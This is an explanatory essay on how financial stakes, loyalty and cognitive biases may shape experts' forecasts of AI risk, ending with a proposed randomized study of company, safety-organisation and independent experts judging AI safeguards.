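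Accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks don't guarantee accurate forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate across the resolved questions on all subjects. Individual forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk. The short-term results therefore don't show whose estimate of extinction risk deserves more trust.

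### When evidence or stakes changed

LEAP has asked the same panellists some questions twice. In one, they rated how large an effect AI will have had on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts' average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in the earlier tournament, raised their ratings more. This looks like learning from events, but the comparison doesn't track people whose jobs or shareholdings changed, so it can't show how having a stake in AI affects estimates.

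A few public cases come closer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said that he could now speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. This is consistent with his ties to Google having limited what he said. But he had become more worried before he left, because of how quickly AI systems were improving, so leaving didn't cause his increased worry.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take back former employees' shares. His case shows that a large financial stake doesn't always keep someone from speaking out. But people who speak out after leaving are a selected group, so his case is no guide to how many colleagues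 with similar doubts stayed quiet.

### Errors that nobody had a reason to make

The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains an error that a personal stake in the answer can't easily explain. A group of 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. Others, chosen at random, gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability should be no higher. Random assignment gave the two groups similar jobs and interests on average. The more specific wording probably made the disaster easier to imagine, which points to the conjunction fallacy or availability.

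The ransomware study by Murray and colleagues contains similar signs. Besides the expert whose figure fell below the baseline, another gave identical answers for tasks of different difficulty. That expert may have reasonably thought that harder tasks add nothing at a certain stage of an attack, but fatigue or a misread question is at least as likely after dozens of estimates. Neither expert's answer is much evidence of a motive. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The same nine people, with the same stakes, answered both kinds of question, so the format probably explains much of that difference.

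An outdated revenue figure in the questionnaire may also have misled the forecasters in the Epoch AI study. The questionnaire put the three companies' combined yearly revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the questionnaire's total. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion, so the outdated figure could account for about 40% of the shortfall.

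The equalizing bias, a tendency to spread points evenly across categories, could also have raised the Delphi study's estimates. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2%, but started from an even 20 points per level and adjusted only halfway, would answer 11%. Nobody has shown that the panel did this, and the estimates may be sincere and reasonable, since a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Giving half the experts a form with different categories would show how much the layout matters.

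Analysts can also introduce errors when they report experts' estimates. LEAP's panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Institute changed the wording after commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post announcing the panel, objected that the two are different. A panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will say "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will.

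### Accusations from both sides

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that people who work on AI risk are paid to predict doom, and that readers should judge their statements accordingly. His own firm invests in AI companies, so readers could discount his optimism for the same reason.

Others accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to prompt regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

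The opposite charge is that companies play down the danger. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, saying that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

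Critics also suspect the surveys themselves of bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that effective altruism's concern with extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. LEAP received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism. Yet most of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' predictions of imminent superintelligence, and giving less weight to panellists with ties to the movement changed little. An Australian bank paid for the Delphi study, whose results are much more alarming than LEAP's. The funder's presumed interest does not predict the result well in either case.

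The influence of reputation and loyalty is harder to trace than the influence of money. Field writes that the debate has become tribal, with each side using labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" for the other, which makes it harder for anyone to change sides.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an estimate

An expert who owns shares in an AI company could have a motive to give a low estimate, which helps the company avoid regulation, or a high one, which helps burden its rivals with regulation. Since owning shares could explain either estimate, it can't show that the estimate is wrong. Even a motive that clearly favours one answer only makes that answer weaker evidence.

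Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent tester calls a safe system safe 80% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. For an employee of the system's developer, those rates are 90% and 60%.

| Who is speaking | Chance it is safe if they call it safe | Chance it is dangerous if they call it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 80% | 80% |
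| Company employee | 60% | 80% |

The employee's reassurance should raise our confidence that the system is safe, but by less than the tester's. If she called every system safe, her opinion would leave the chance that this one is safe at 50%. Her motive is not evidence that the system is dangerous. When she warns of danger, against her interest, her warning is as strong evidence as the tester's. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a campaigner who has something to gain from a warning.

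Her reasons also need to be judged on their merits. If she cites a test that anyone can repeat, its result doesn't depend on who cited it. Suspicion can itself cause errors. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones.

### A study that could separate the causes

A research team could apply most of the tests to working experts at modest cost. It might recruit 60 people from four AI companies, 60 from safety organisations and 60 independent specialists in computer security. Paying them all LEAP's rate of $2,000 a year would cost $360,000 a year. Company staff would be the hardest to recruit, since LEAP had only 20 from the five leading companies.

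Before the experts see any evidence, an outside body would record their shares, grants, public statements, close professional ties and preferred result. All the experts would then receive the same test records for eight safeguards, two from each company. They would rate the quality of each test before learning its result. They would also estimate the chance that outside testers will break each safeguard within six months.

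The team would vary four things at random:

- whether the records name the company that made the safeguard;
- whether the question is about the chance that the safeguard will hold or the chance that it will fail;
- whether the expert first sees a low or a high number, such as 5% or 30%, that a computer has openly picked at random;
- whether the expert's answer will appear in public under his or her name, or stay private with the outside body.

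Each company employee would see one of the employer's safeguards with its name and the other without. The invented results below show how the team could interpret the answers. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the estimated chance that a safeguard will fail.

| Change | Company staff, judging their own safeguards | Safety organisations | Independent experts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
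| High number shown instead of low | +8 | +8 | +8 | Anchoring |
| Company named instead of hidden | −6 | 0 | 0 | Loyalty, a stake or private knowledge |
| Answer public instead of private | −6 | +6 | 0 | Distorted reports in both camps |

Varying a question's wording is another way to check for cognitive error. If one random group gives a safeguard an 80% chance of holding and another gives it a 30% chance of failing, the answers add up to 110% instead of 100%. A similar excess in all three camps would suggest that the wording caused it.

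The outcomes would help show whether company staff's estimates reflect private knowledge or loyalty. If staff give lower risk estimates for safeguards they recognise, and those safeguards hold more often than outsiders expected, the staff probably knew something useful. If the safeguards fail as often as outsiders expected, loyalty or a stake in the company becomes a more likely explanation. The team would pay for accuracy on these questions, though the payments would be small compared with a large shareholding.

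The study would need most of its 60 company employees. If the difference between an employee's two answers typically varies by about 15 points from person to person, 60 people would usually be enough to detect an average effect of five or six points. With 20 people, the effect would have to be nine or ten points. Some staff would recognise their own safeguard without its name, so the study would underestimate the effect.

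At the end, the experts could privately estimate the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years. Nobody could score those estimates soon, but the team could check whether the experts whose answers about the safeguards favored their own interests also gave the most convenient long-term estimates.
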